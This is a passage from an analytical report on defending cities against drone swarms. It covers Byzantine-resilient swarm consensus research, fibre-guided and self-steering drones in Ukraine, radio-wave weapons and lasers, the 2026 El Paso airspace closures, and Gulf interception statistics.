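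Wardega and colleagues simulated a swarm of that size tracking a moving target. Once the robots had blocked every compromised member, they followed the target with almost no error. When the robots instead discarded extreme values, they either accepted the false reports or, with F set at 100, failed to spread information about the target at all.

Unlike quarantine, this method lets the swarm act on false reports until accusations expose the robots sending them. A drone formation near a building might crash before then. The method also depends on honest robots never making a false accusation, but real sensors will sometimes cause one. Wardega and colleagues ruled out fake identities by assuming that a central authority issues all the keys.

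### Shared ledgers and votes on membership

Other researchers have used blockchains, the technology behind Bitcoin, to give swarms a shared record. Every robot keeps a copy, no single robot can alter the record, and the copies stay consistent without a central computer.

*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a system in which a robot has to spend digital tokens to send a report. It earns tokens if the report agrees with the swarm's estimate and loses them if it doesn't, so robots that keep sending false reports run out of tokens. Twenty-four small ground robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles and estimated the proportion of white ones. Even with nine compromised robots that always reported no white tiles, the typical error stayed below 2.2 percentage points.

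In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made the rules stricter. The swarm accepts or rejects a claim only when robots holding more than two-thirds of the tokens have staked them on it. Attackers with less than a third of the tokens can't block a decision by staying silent or supply half of the votes. In tests, twelve ground robots had to agree on the colour of a landmark while one to four of them attacked. The swarm never accepted a false claim in 160 trials with attackers.

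The method can tolerate at most four attackers out of twelve. At that limit, a single mistake by an honest robot can change the outcome of a vote. In 400 longer simulated trials with four attackers, the attackers gained control five times.

The time this takes is a bigger obstacle for drones. In the simulations, the first agreement took an average of six minutes, longer than the average flight in the study of The Hague, and later ones took an average of 3.7 minutes, close to the length of that flight. Faster robots could collect the reports sooner, but a drone has to stay in the air while it waits.

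Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, studied swarms that let unknown robots join. They found that the method of Strobel and colleagues failed when half of the initial swarm was compromised, because honest newcomers then looked like the outliers. In the system Zakir and colleagues designed, robots vote by submitting lists of members to remove, and a robot has to leave when it appears on at least half of the lists. Newcomers can't vote until they have made a set number of valid reports.

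Lengthening this probation prevented a complete takeover in one simulation, in which compromised robots kept joining a healthy swarm of twelve. When newcomers could vote after one valid report, the compromised robots voted out the honest ones and took over completely. When newcomers had to make ten valid reports first, the compromised share still rose as high as 80 percent, but it fell below a third after compromised robots stopped arriving.

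A swarm with so many compromised members would hardly be safe over a street while it recovered. The votes also removed some honest robots, mainly when the compromised ones deliberately stayed close to the average. Probation for newcomers looks sensible for drones, but only with a limit on how quickly they can join.

### Honest drones in a false consensus

Blocklists and votes depend on a core of honest drones that keep reporting what they sense. In some swarms, drones adjust their reports to match their neighbours', which normally helps to correct individual mistakes. *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when some of those neighbours are compromised. In each round of the model, an honest drone may copy a neighbour's behaviour, and can end up reporting the opposite of what it senses.

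The simulations had 500 drones, each with ten neighbours, and a ground station that combined their reports. When a third of the drones were compromised and falsified four out of five reports, false reports outnumbered true ones within about two rounds. A companion article, *Defending Consensus-Based Cooperative Sensing Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found that about 60 percent of honest drones were misled.

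Majority voting then gave the wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time. Reputation scoring did no better, because it rewarded drones for agreeing with a majority that was already wrong. All of these methods worked well under a weaker attack, in which the compromised drones falsified fewer than half of their reports.

The proposed remedy doesn't look for the compromised drones. The ground station predicts how many honest drones have been drawn in and reads the reports accordingly. If 60 percent are misled and sensors are wrong 10 percent of the time, the share of false reports among honest drones is

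0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

A majority for "no target" is then evidence of a target. With this correction, the ground station was right at least 99.9 percent of the time under the strong attack.

This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The ground station has to know roughly how many drones are compromised and how often they lie, although accuracy stayed above 99 percent when those estimates were off by 20 percent. The model also assumes that attackers never change their behaviour. Even with no attackers, copying alone led half of the drones to misreport. Majority voting was then no better than a coin toss, and the correction was right only 83 to 85 percent of the time.

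Ren and colleagues attribute this to their copying rule, not to cooperative sensing in general. Designers would probably do better to avoid such a rule than to correct for it afterwards. For example, each drone could send its own reading to the ground station before it sees the other drones' readings.

### Tests on real robots

Few of these defences have left the simulator, and hardly any evidence comes from drones.

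| Defence | Tested on |
|---|---|
| SHARKS steering rules | Simulation only |
| Audit, presence checks and quarantine | Simulated drones |
| Radio patterns | Two quadcopters and ten ground robots, indoors |
| Accusations and blocklist | Simulated ground robots |
| Token ledger | Up to 24 ground robots |
| Two-thirds agreement | 12 ground robots |
| Votes on membership | Simulation, with a few runs on small ground robots |
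| Correction for a false consensus | Simulation only |

Ground robots are a fair test of whether robots can run a ledger on small computers and agree over short-range radio, but not of flight, because a ground robot that loses track of its neighbours can stop. When Mahesh and colleagues replaced their simplified drones with a model that had realistic weight and motors, eight drones crashed in 60 missions after overshooting in narrow passages. The defences still worked, but the drones needed more time to brake.

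A drone excluded from the swarm's decisions is still in the air. In the trials by Pacheco and colleagues, some of the attacking robots stood in front of the landmark and blocked the others' view, which no ledger could prevent. A compromised drone could also get in the way of other drones, which could no longer rely on its reported position to avoid it. They would need their own cameras or other obstacle sensors.

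## Drones that fly without a radio link, from 2022

Jamming has no effect on a drone that flies without radio commands or satellite navigation. Makers of counter-drone systems could mostly ignore such drones in 2019, but the war in Ukraine has since made them common. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies jammed each other's drones so heavily that each had a strong reason to do without the radio link.

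### What jamming achieved

In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. According to Forces News' *Ukraine losing 10,000 UAV drones a month as it battles Russia*, the estimate covers losses to both counter-drone weapons and Russian electronic warfare (jamming, spoofing and related methods). The share lost to jamming alone is therefore unknown. James Patton Rogers, a professor of war studies, told Business Insider that the figure was probably too high but still showed how effective Russia's electronic warfare had become.

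RUSI also reported that Russia had a major electronic warfare system about every six miles along a front of some 750 miles. Each of those roughly 125 systems would have had to bring down fewer than three drones a day to reach 10,000 a month, so the estimate is at least possible. But it fits poorly with Molloy's later study for the Australian Army Research Centre, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which is based on 38 interviews and puts Ukraine's total use of drones at about 10,000 a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. Either one of the figures is wrong or they count different kinds of drone.

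Ukraine's jammers were also effective. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that the share of Russian drones "lost" to Ukrainian electronic warfare had risen to 45 percent over two months, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. This figure is uncertain too, because a drone that disappears from a defender's screens may have crashed or flown on unnoticed.

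### Drones on a cable

Some drones avoid jamming by using a cable instead of a radio link. The drone trails an optical fibre, a glass thread about as thin as a human hair, which carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the camera picture back. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, first documented a Russian drone of this kind on 7 March 2024, and Ukrainian forces had their own a week later, according to Molloy. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that it had built such a drone in 2022, when the cable was still extremely expensive.

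Radio receivers can't detect a fibre-guided drone or locate its pilot, because neither transmits radio signals. Protocol takeover also fails, because there is no radio control link to take over. The defender has to find the drone by radar, sound or sight and then stop it physically.

*20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-guided drones made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth. The Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, and a soldier told Molloy that radio-controlled drones remain relevant. *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (NV, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 Beskrestnov, by then a presidential adviser, warned that Russian forces had also begun using another fibre-guided type more often.

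These drones had their clearest battlefield effect in Russia's Kursk region, where Ukrainian troops held territory for seven months. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, judged that fibre-guided drones helped make the Ukrainian position unsustainable before Ukraine withdrew in March 2025. Part of its evidence is video that Russian war bloggers chose to publish, which shows where the drones were used but not how often they failed.

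The cable's weight makes the drone less agile and reduces what it can carry. In the woods of Kursk the cable could catch on trees, so pilots had to fly slowly, and Ukrainian soldiers shot some of the drones down with shotguns. Lamp posts, overhead wires and traffic would probably cause similar problems in a city. But walls weaken radio signals and not signals inside a fibre, and Molloy's interviewees describe these drones flying inside buildings. Police also can't fire shotguns over a crowd as freely as soldiers can in a forest.

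### Drones that steer themselves

Other drones rely on a radio link until the last part of the flight. A person chooses the target, and software then steers the drone to it using the camera picture, even if a jammer cuts the link. The software typically steers for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*.

The most widely quoted estimate of the effect comes from Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that self-steering raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The report calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but that is true only if the starting rate is 20 percent; from 10 percent, the improvement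 is seven- to eightfold. The report also notes that precision is not very high, and that a hit may mean landing within a reasonable distance of the target.

*Forbes* (Euromaidan Press, 2025), a summary of an article in that magazine, contrasted developers' claims of an 80 percent hit rate with the mixed results that frontline commanders reported. Its headline was that human pilots were still better. The ability to fly without a link probably does improve hit rates, since a drone that keeps going when its link fails should hit more often than one that doesn't, but the size of the improvement is much less certain than the percentages suggest.

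Self-steering can also make a city's jammers less effective. Suppose a jammer beside a stadium reaches 500 metres, and an approaching drone steers itself for the last 1,000 metres. By the time the drone comes within the jammer's range, it no longer needs its radio link. To interrupt the link in time, the jammer would have to reach beyond 1,000 metres, and its signal would then cover more than four times as much of the city.

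### What jammers can still do

Jamming remains part of Kyiv's air defence. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, visited a unit that disrupts the navigation of Russian drones heading for the capital. Its commanding officer showed them maps of flight paths from before and after the equipment arrived, which showed that the drones had begun to avoid the area. Detours use fuel and so shorten a drone's range. Some drones turn back whenever the jamming starts and advance again when it stops, and the officer said his unit could keep these circling until they ran out of fuel.

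The unit also used a false command that made drones disconnect from their operators and fall, but it worked only for a time. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary" because the other side eventually finds a countermeasure. A city police force that keeps the same jammer for ten years cannot rely on it as an army can, because an army can adapt its equipment every few weeks.

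Drones that still depend on radio have also become harder to jam. In 2026, Russian drones over Kyiv began relaying one another's signals, which let a pilot steer them far beyond the range of a single radio. According to Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, Russia released footage on 29 September of a drone hitting a business centre in the city while still under its pilot's control and sending video despite the jamming.

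Jamming can still stop the consumer drones that police usually encounter, but it can no longer be the main defence against an attacker who expects it.

### Coordination in combat

Reports from Ukraine often call any large drone attack a swarm, but neither side had used true swarms on a large scale as of August 2026, according to Veselov's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi.

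In its mass drone attacks, Russia sends hundreds of drones in one night, including decoys to use up the defenders' ammunition. Most of the drones follow assigned routes, and Veselov knows of no public evidence that they share out targets or reorganise after losses. The drones that relay radio signals over Kyiv are closer to a swarm because they depend on one another for communication. But a pilot still steers them, so the network only extends human control.

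The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a different arrangement for carrying supplies, in which an operator marks an area on a map and a single system plans the routes for the whole group and prevents collisions. The drones fly without GPS, and the operator takes manual control of each one for the last few minutes. The ministry says one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. By the definitions used earlier, this is a centrally coordinated fleet. The ministry also says that flying without GPS makes the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare, but that they rely on secure communications. Jamming those communications would at least interfere with the operator's control of the final approach.

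Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer comes closest to creating a true swarm. The operator sets the mission and target area, and the drones divide the work among themselves and adjust when one drops out.

In September 2025 combat missions used at most eight drones, but tests had used up to 25 and the company was preparing one with 100, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. The drones cost more than ordinary ones. At one stage they exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network, a problem that gets worse in larger swarms. If every drone reports to every other, three drones send 6 messages per round and 25 send 600.

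| Use | Number of drones | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Russian mass attacks | Hundreds | Mostly routes assigned before launch |
| Russian drones sharing a radio network | At least two | Drones pass signals along; a pilot steers |
| Ukrainian supply flights | A group under one operator | One system plans every route |
| Ukrainian swarm software | Usually three, up to eight | Drones divide tasks and react to losses |

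Estimates of how much Ukraine uses the software vary widely. According to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, the company's systems had flown more than 10,000 missions by the time of the Wall Street Journal report. A year later Fink and Westlake, who develop the software, put the total at more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. But Robert Tollast writes in a 2026 RUSI commentary, *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, that nobody has used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

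These statements may all be true. The company counts missions that its software supported, which could include flights by a single drone or by groups whose operator made most of the decisions. Tollast prefers to describe today's technology as one operator controlling many machines. Rozouvan (2026) reported in April, in *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability*, that a supplier plans to send Ukraine thousands of drones able to fly as swarms, but this is not evidence that drones have swarmed in combat.

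For a city, Tollast's description matters more than the dispute over the word. A 2007 study predicted that one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect automation, but according to Tollast, one person can now control 100. A mass attack used to need a pilot for every drone or a military staff to plan the routes. Software is reducing both needs, whether or not the drones coordinate with one another.

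### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used 117 small drones to attack Russian air bases that housed long-range bombers, damaging or destroying some of Russia's most valuable aircraft. The bases were thousands of kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, much farther than such drones can fly, so Ukraine launched them from inside Russia.

Distance had protected the bases mainly by giving warning. An aircraft flying 1,000 kilometres at 200 kilometres an hour is in the air for five hours, which gives radar stations along the way many chances to detect it. A small drone launched three kilometres from its target and flying at 100 kilometres an hour arrives in less than two minutes. Defences that watch a border do not help against it, so distance from a war does not by itself protect a city from small drones.

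The operation was not a swarm. Tollast calls it "swarm-like" because the drones used autopilot and image recognition software, but Veselov finds no collective decision-making among them and attributes the operation's success to eighteen months of planning. Veselov adds that a single exceptional strike is not a lasting capability, because the attacker would have to repeat it against a defender who has learned how it worked. Investigators also have a long time to notice eighteen months of preparations, and may be more likely to do so in a country at peace than in one whose security services face a foreign army.

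### Whether terrorist groups will follow

Terrorist groups may be able to copy these methods, partly because the equipment is cheap and easy to get. In Ukraine, soldiers who flew drones as a hobby did much of the early development of small attack drones, building on commercial equipment and software. Self-steering reduces the need for trained pilots and could allow one person to send several drones. That person need not be nearby, so the attack may seem less risky to them. The drones also film their own flights, which suits groups that want publicity.

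This argument rests partly on the decline of jamming. Islamic State's small drones caused alarm and delayed operations in Iraq in the 2010s but did little serious damage, largely because American forces jammed them. A group with drones that can't be jammed would not face that obstacle. Police outside a war zone also have less equipment and stricter rules about when they may act.

In *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Paterson and Khalil (2026) agree that armed groups often borrow from the battlefield. Their example is aerial hijacking, which Peruvian revolutionaries first used in 1931 and many other groups later adopted. They describe Operation Spider's Web as a "blueprint" for attacks in countries at peace as well as at war, and say that plots involving drones have increased sharply over the past five years. The Australian Federal Police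 funded the project behind the brief.

Paterson and Khalil distinguish domestic extremists from armed groups that already use drones in large numbers. Hamas, which had Iranian support, flew more than 100 modified commercial drones during its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, and the Houthis in Yemen have used long-range drones with Iranian help. These groups hold territory where they can build and test equipment, and a state supplies them. Domestic extremists have neither advantage, and Paterson and Khalil conclude that they will not be able to match what armies do in Ukraine.

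### Reasons for doubt

One reason is the skill required. The CSIS estimate implies that drones without self-steering failed at least eight times out of ten, even though soldiers flew them with military support. A former operator of small attack drones, writing for the military affairs site War on the Rocks, ended a deployment "a bit disillusioned" with them. Skill matters less with self-steering, since Euromaidan Press reported that some of the newer drones need only 30 minutes of training. But building such a drone is much harder than flying one. Paterson and Khalil note that developing autonomous navigation takes advanced programming, test facilities and specialist knowledge, which a small group working in secret would find hard to assemble.

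Reliability is another problem. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports a RUSI study's finding that only around a tenth of strike drones get through Russian air defences to their targets. This is weaker evidence about attacks on cities, because Russia's defences are much denser than any around a city square. The difficulty of coordinating drones is more relevant. Professional engineers who could test their drones in a war were still working with groups of eight, and had overloaded their own network in getting that far. An amateur group would be more likely to fly several drones separately than to build a swarm, though separate drones could still overwhelm a city's defences.

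Paterson and Khalil list cases going back to the 1990s, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo looked into using a remote-controlled helicopter, but none of the cases in peacetime cities involved a swarm. Where they give the number of drones in these cases, the largest is three, in an American plot that police stopped in 2011. Two drones carried explosives in the failed attempt to kill Venezuela's president in 2018. Police made arrests over alleged or planned drone attacks in Britain in 2023, the United States in 2024, and Belgium and Australia in 2025. In other cases drones were used only for observation. The gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 had used one to observe his targets beforehand.

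The number of cases rose sharply from a handful but is still small, and part of the rise may reflect police looking harder for drones. The list also leaves out plots that nobody discovered and that came to nothing. In most of the plots that Paterson and Khalil describe, investigators made arrests before a drone took off, which is encouraging for police work but provides almost no evidence of how a city's counter-drone equipment would have performed.

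## Radio-wave weapons and lasers over populated areas, from 2025

Guns, nets and interceptor drones usually stop one drone at a time. A radio-wave weapon's pulse affects every drone in its beam, including those controlled through a cable and those that steer themselves. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, radio-wave weapons appear to be the only technology that can stop a large swarm of small drones at once.

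A laser has to stay on one drone for a period called the dwell time, and the operator then has to aim at the next. The number of drones that one laser can stop is roughly

n = t / (d + r),

where t is the time the drones spend within range, d is the dwell time and r is the time needed to re-aim. Suppose the laser reaches one kilometre, burns for four seconds and takes two seconds to re-aim. Consumer drones flying at 15 metres per second are within range for 67 seconds, so the laser stops 11 of them. Iranian Shahed-136 attack drones fly at about 51 metres per second, and the same laser stops only three. Real dwell times vary with the laser's power, the distance and the drone.

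### What a shot costs

Both weapons run on electricity, so they can't run out of ammunition and each shot is cheap. The British government says a shot from its radio-wave weapon costs 10 pence. A Coyote, an interceptor missile that the US Army uses against drones, costs about $126,500.

*Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Brigadier General Matt Ross is sceptical of comparisons based only on the cost per shot. Ross directs Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates American counter-drone work. He gave the example of a system with a purchase price of $6 million. It would have to stop 48 drones before it became cheaper than Coyotes. A police force guarding a stadium might never stop that many, though an army at war might do so in days.

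### The public tests

In April 2025, soldiers from the Royal Artillery used a radio-wave weapon to bring down two drone swarms in a single engagement at a live-firing range in south-west Wales. They disabled more than 100 drones across the trials, according to Ruitenberg (2025), in *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm*. A group of companies led by Thales UK built the weapon, which has a range of up to one kilometre. The government had spent more than £40 million on this kind of weapon by then, and suggested that it could also help protect airports. The Ministry of Defence statement that Ruitenberg reported did not include the number of drones in each swarm, so the result is hard to compare with later ones.

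The largest American demonstration took place on 26 August 2025 at Camp Atterbury, a military site in Indiana. Epirus (2025) reported that its Leonidas radio-wave weapon disabled all 61 drones in five scenarios, including 49 with one pulse. The other scenarios were smaller but arguably more relevant to a city. According to New Atlas, the weapon stopped two groups of three drones that approached from opposite directions without warning. It also disabled two drones one after the other, starting with the one an audience member chose, and dropped a single drone into a safe zone set in advance.

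American demonstrations since then have been smaller. In June 2026, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, an Army prototype based on Leonidas brought down a group of 12 drones, according to Scoles in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then used a laser called LOCUST to stop one more. The largest reported number is now 51 drones disabled at once, by a weapon from the Turkish company Aselsan. Morales (2026) reported the result in November in *Defense firm’s EMP ‘Dragon’ weapon fries 51 jam-proof drones simultaneously*, and wrote that the weapon was designed to defeat fibre-guided drones.

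### What the tests leave out

These results show that one pulse can bring down dozens of drones, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it will. If the 61 drones in Indiana had been independent trials, bringing them all down would rule out a failure rate above about 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But one pulse brought down 49 of them under the same conditions, so they were not independent. If each of the five scenarios counts as one trial, the same calculation rules out only a failure rate above 45 percent.

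Epirus invited the audience, and Axios was the only news outlet at the test, according to Unmanned Airspace. According to Overt Defense's *Epirus Leonidas System Disables 49-Drone Swarm in Successful Test* (2025), the 49 drones were small quadcopters similar to commercial ones. They may therefore be a fair stand-in for the drones police would face, but not for purpose-built military drones.

Pettyjohn and Campbell published their study two weeks after the Indiana demonstration. They criticised American counter-drone testing in general and did not single out that event. They argue that testers often use unrealistic imitations of enemy drones and crude tests of electromagnetic weapons, which gives the armed forces a "false sense of confidence". They still want the Army to consider moving money from lasers to radio-wave weapons if further tests in realistic conditions go well.

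The U.S. Army sent four 50-kilowatt lasers to the Middle East in 2024, and soldiers found them cumbersome and ineffective. Pettyjohn and Campbell think too little testing beforehand may be the reason, because fear of hitting satellites and other objects in the sky severely limits where and how the Army can fire a laser. Dust, humidity and bad weather also weaken the beam. By September 2025 the United States had spent $3.3 billion over ten years on lasers and radio-wave weapons without bringing any into full operational use.

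A year-long trial at American military bases should produce better evidence. In October 2026 the Pentagon chose three lasers and the Leonidas for it. Service members will operate and maintain the weapons themselves while the Pentagon collects data on performance, cost and upkeep. However, the bases announced in May are mostly far from large cities, except for Fort Bliss, beside El Paso in Texas. In August Ross said only that he believed Fort Bliss was still on the list.

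### El Paso, February 2026

Late on Tuesday 10 February 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered the airspace around El Paso, a city of nearly 700,000 people, closed for ten days. It cited "special security reasons" and did not warn the city, the airport or the hospitals. It lifted the order a few hours later, on Wednesday. By then airlines had cancelled 14 flights, and medical evacuation flights had diverted to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away.

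Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the FAA and the Pentagon had acted against a Mexican drug cartel's drone and that "the threat has been neutralized". Unnamed officials gave reporters a different explanation. *Pete Hegseth’s plan to test anti-cartel lasers* (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted to test an anti-drone laser near the border, and that the FAA first wanted to make sure it was safe for airliners. *El Paso flights resume after anti-drone laser testing* (Crellin, 2026) reported that the two agencies had planned to meet about it on 20 February. The military went ahead without waiting for the meeting, and the FAA closed the airspace.

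A US official told NPR that Customs and Border Protection, the border agency, had already fired the laser earlier that week with the Pentagon's permission. The target now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon, according to Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), which carried the NPR report. The accounts differ on almost every important point:

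| Question | Duffy's statement | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the FAA close the airspace? | A cartel drone had crossed the border | The FAA had not agreed to the laser |
| Who used the laser? | No mention of a laser | The border agency (Michigan Public); the Army (Crellin); unclear whether anyone had fired it (Kim and colleagues) |
| What was the target? | A cartel drone | Apparently a party balloon (Michigan Public) |

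The press account of the closure is more convincing than the official one. A Homeland Security official had told Congress that more than 27,000 drones came within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or almost 150 a day. If one drone were enough to close the airspace for ten days, El Paso's airport would almost always be closed. Veronica Escobar, who represents the city in Congress, said the official account did not add up, and Mexico's president said she had no information about drones at the border.

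The claim that the object was a balloon is less certain because it comes from an unnamed official. Seven months later, Scoles still wrote only that the object "might have been" a balloon.

About two weeks after the closure, the military used a laser near Fort Hancock, also in Texas, to shoot down a Customs and Border Protection drone that it considered a threat. The FAA suddenly closed airspace again, according to Ding (2026) in *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*.

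In both cases the weapon worked, but the operators misjudged what they were looking at. A demonstration on a firing range can't reveal this kind of error, because everyone there knows the targets are drones. Checking more carefully, however, gives a drone more time to attack. In October 2023, American soldiers at a base in Syria had to identify an approaching drone by sight before firing. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that this took too long, and the drone hit the base.

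### The agreements that followed

The FAA and the Pentagon tested the laser together at White Sands in March 2026. On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that, with proper safety controls, the laser did not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft. The agreement that followed lets the military use such lasers along the southern border in conditions approved in advance, which should make sudden closures rarer, according to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026). The agreement is an improvement on February, but it covers only one type of weapon in one region.

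On 9 November 2026, the Departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice signed a broader agreement. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the FAA will review the safety of proposed counter-drone systems, share any data that point to danger and recommend ways to reduce the risk. The FAA can also take further precautions itself, including restricting airspace. The departments will work with the Federal Communications Commission, the communications regulator, while they develop new systems, according to Prokerala's *USA expand counter-drone cooperation* (2026).

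The departments did not publish the text, and the Pentagon declined to provide it, so outsiders can't check whether a department must wait for the FAA's assessment before it fires. That question mattered most in El Paso. Neither Vincent nor Prokerala mentions any FAA power to forbid a weapon. If the FAA can only advise and close airspace, it could be in the same position as in February, though with much earlier notice.

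Hegseth said the military had shown on the border that lasers can operate "rapidly and safely alongside civilian aviation". The two closures are hard to reconcile with that claim, although both came before the safety assessment. The military is also deploying lasers away from the border. The day before the agreement, military officials confirmed that they had placed counter-drone defences in and around Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida estate, at the Secret Service's request. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration launches US counter-drone safety strategy* identified one of them as the LOCUST laser.

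### Electronics, aircraft and satellites in the beam

The publicly described safety reviews cover aircraft, navigation and communications, but not the other electronics that a radio-wave weapon can damage. Pettyjohn and Campbell rate the risk of accidental damage to friendly electronics as high even for armed forces, which know what equipment they have nearby. Nobody has a list of all the electronics in a city district, where the beam might reach lifts, traffic signals or hospital equipment.

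The danger depends partly on the angle of the beam. A drone flying 50 metres up and one kilometre away is only about 3 degrees above the horizon, so a weapon on the ground has to fire almost level across the city. The beam continues past the drone, and one kilometre further on its centre is only 100 metres high, so it would hit any taller building in its path. The pulse spreads as it travels and falls to about a quarter of its strength at twice the distance, but a building just behind the drone would receive a pulse almost as strong as the one that hits the drone.

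Firing steeply upwards avoids hitting buildings, but a laser beam that misses its target or burns through it keeps going and may reach an aircraft or a satellite. The FAA can keep aircraft away if it knows in advance where and when the weapon will fire, as at a stadium on match day. It can't clear the airspace during a surprise attack that lasts a minute. Closing the airspace as a precaution also does harm, as the diverted medical flights in El Paso showed.

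These weapons also have a short range. The British weapon reaches one kilometre, and Pettyjohn and Campbell put the range of radio-wave weapons at only a few kilometres. They call these weapons a last line of defence, because if the pulse fails, the drones are too close for anything else to stop them. A city of 100 square kilometres would need about 40 weapons with a one-kilometre range to cover every street, even if no buildings blocked a beam. The US Army's July 2025 contract for two more Leonidas-type systems was worth $43.5 million, or nearly $22 million each if the price covered nothing else. At that price, 40 would cost almost $900 million. These weapons are therefore more likely to protect a few fixed places, such as an airport or a stadium, than a whole city. Andy Lowery, the head of Epirus, has named both as places that will need them.

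### Where the drones come down

Falling debris caused casualties in Gulf and Ukrainian cities in 2026. A laser operator may be able to choose where each drone comes down by waiting until it is over a river or an empty car park, but this leaves less time to deal with the other drones.

The Indiana demonstration suggests that a radio-wave weapon can also bring a single drone down at a chosen spot, but the operator has to allow for the drone's forward speed. Without air resistance, a drone disabled while flying at 15 metres per second and 50 metres up would take about 3.2 seconds to fall and travel another 48 metres forward. In a narrow street, that could carry it into the next block.

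An operator who disables 49 drones with one pulse can choose only when to fire, and each drone falls from wherever it is at that moment. If the drones have already reached a crowd, the wreckage may fall on it. Devin Kowalski of the FBI told reporters in November that the bureau's planning allows for a drone that does no physical harm but starts a stampede, and dozens of drones falling at once could also start one. To bring the drones down over open ground, the defender would have to fire while they were still approaching. Consumer drones cross a range of one kilometre in just over a minute, and there may be people underneath them the whole time.

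## Drone attacks on Gulf and Ukrainian cities in 2026

In 2026 the Gulf states and Ukraine had to stop thousands of drones heading for cities, and they relied mainly on missiles, fighter jets, guns and interceptor drones. Radio-wave weapons and lasers have mostly been used against small groups of drones on firing ranges.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at the Gulf states. These were mass attacks, not swarms. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026) describes large waves of long-range, one-way drones, mostly of the Shahed family, sent to overload the defences. It reports no coordination between the drones in flight, and mentions swarming only as something the US military should develop for its own interceptor drones. Russia also uses Shahed-family drones in its mass attacks on Ukrainian cities.

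The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was the main target in the Gulf. By 8 March it had detected 1,422 drones, about two-thirds of those in the CSIS data. It also published more detailed figures than its neighbours.

### The UAE's figures

The UAE had detected 209 drones and intercepted 195 by the end of 28 February, according to *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026). *UAE intercepts 165 Iranian missiles, 541 drones; 3 killed* (Rediff, 2026) gives the total for the first two days, and *Factbox-Iranian missiles and drones fired at Gulf countries* (Mills, 2026) gives the total published on 3 March.

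| Total up to | Detected | Intercepted | Not intercepted | Share not intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 209 | 195 | 14 | 6.7% |
| 1 March | 541 | 506 | 35 | 6.5% |
| 3 March | 812 | 755 | 57 | 7.0% |

If N drones attack and the defence stops a share p of them, the number that get through is

N × (1 − p).

The share of drones the UAE stopped stayed close to 93 percent as the attack grew nearly fourfold, to 812 drones, so four times as many got through. To keep that number at 14, the UAE would have had to stop 98.3 percent of them.

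A defender that intercepts 93 percent of drones would have only a 48 percent chance of stopping all the drones in a small attack of ten. The same calculation gave ten Dutch police eagles an 11 percent chance.

A larger attack doesn't always do more damage, because the defender may intercept a larger share of the drones. KAS (2026), a German political foundation, reported that 658 long-range drones got past Ukraine's defences in February, down from 751 in January, although Russia sent significantly more. The interception rate rose from 83 to 87 percent. It was at least 89 percent on each of the four February nights when Russia sent around 400 drones, so the heaviest attacks did not lower it, at least at that scale.

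### What the Gulf figures leave out

All these numbers come from governments at war, which have reasons to make their defences look good. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials said the UAE had intercepted every air attack on the first day, but the defence ministry's own count for that day includes 14 drones that the UAE did not intercept.

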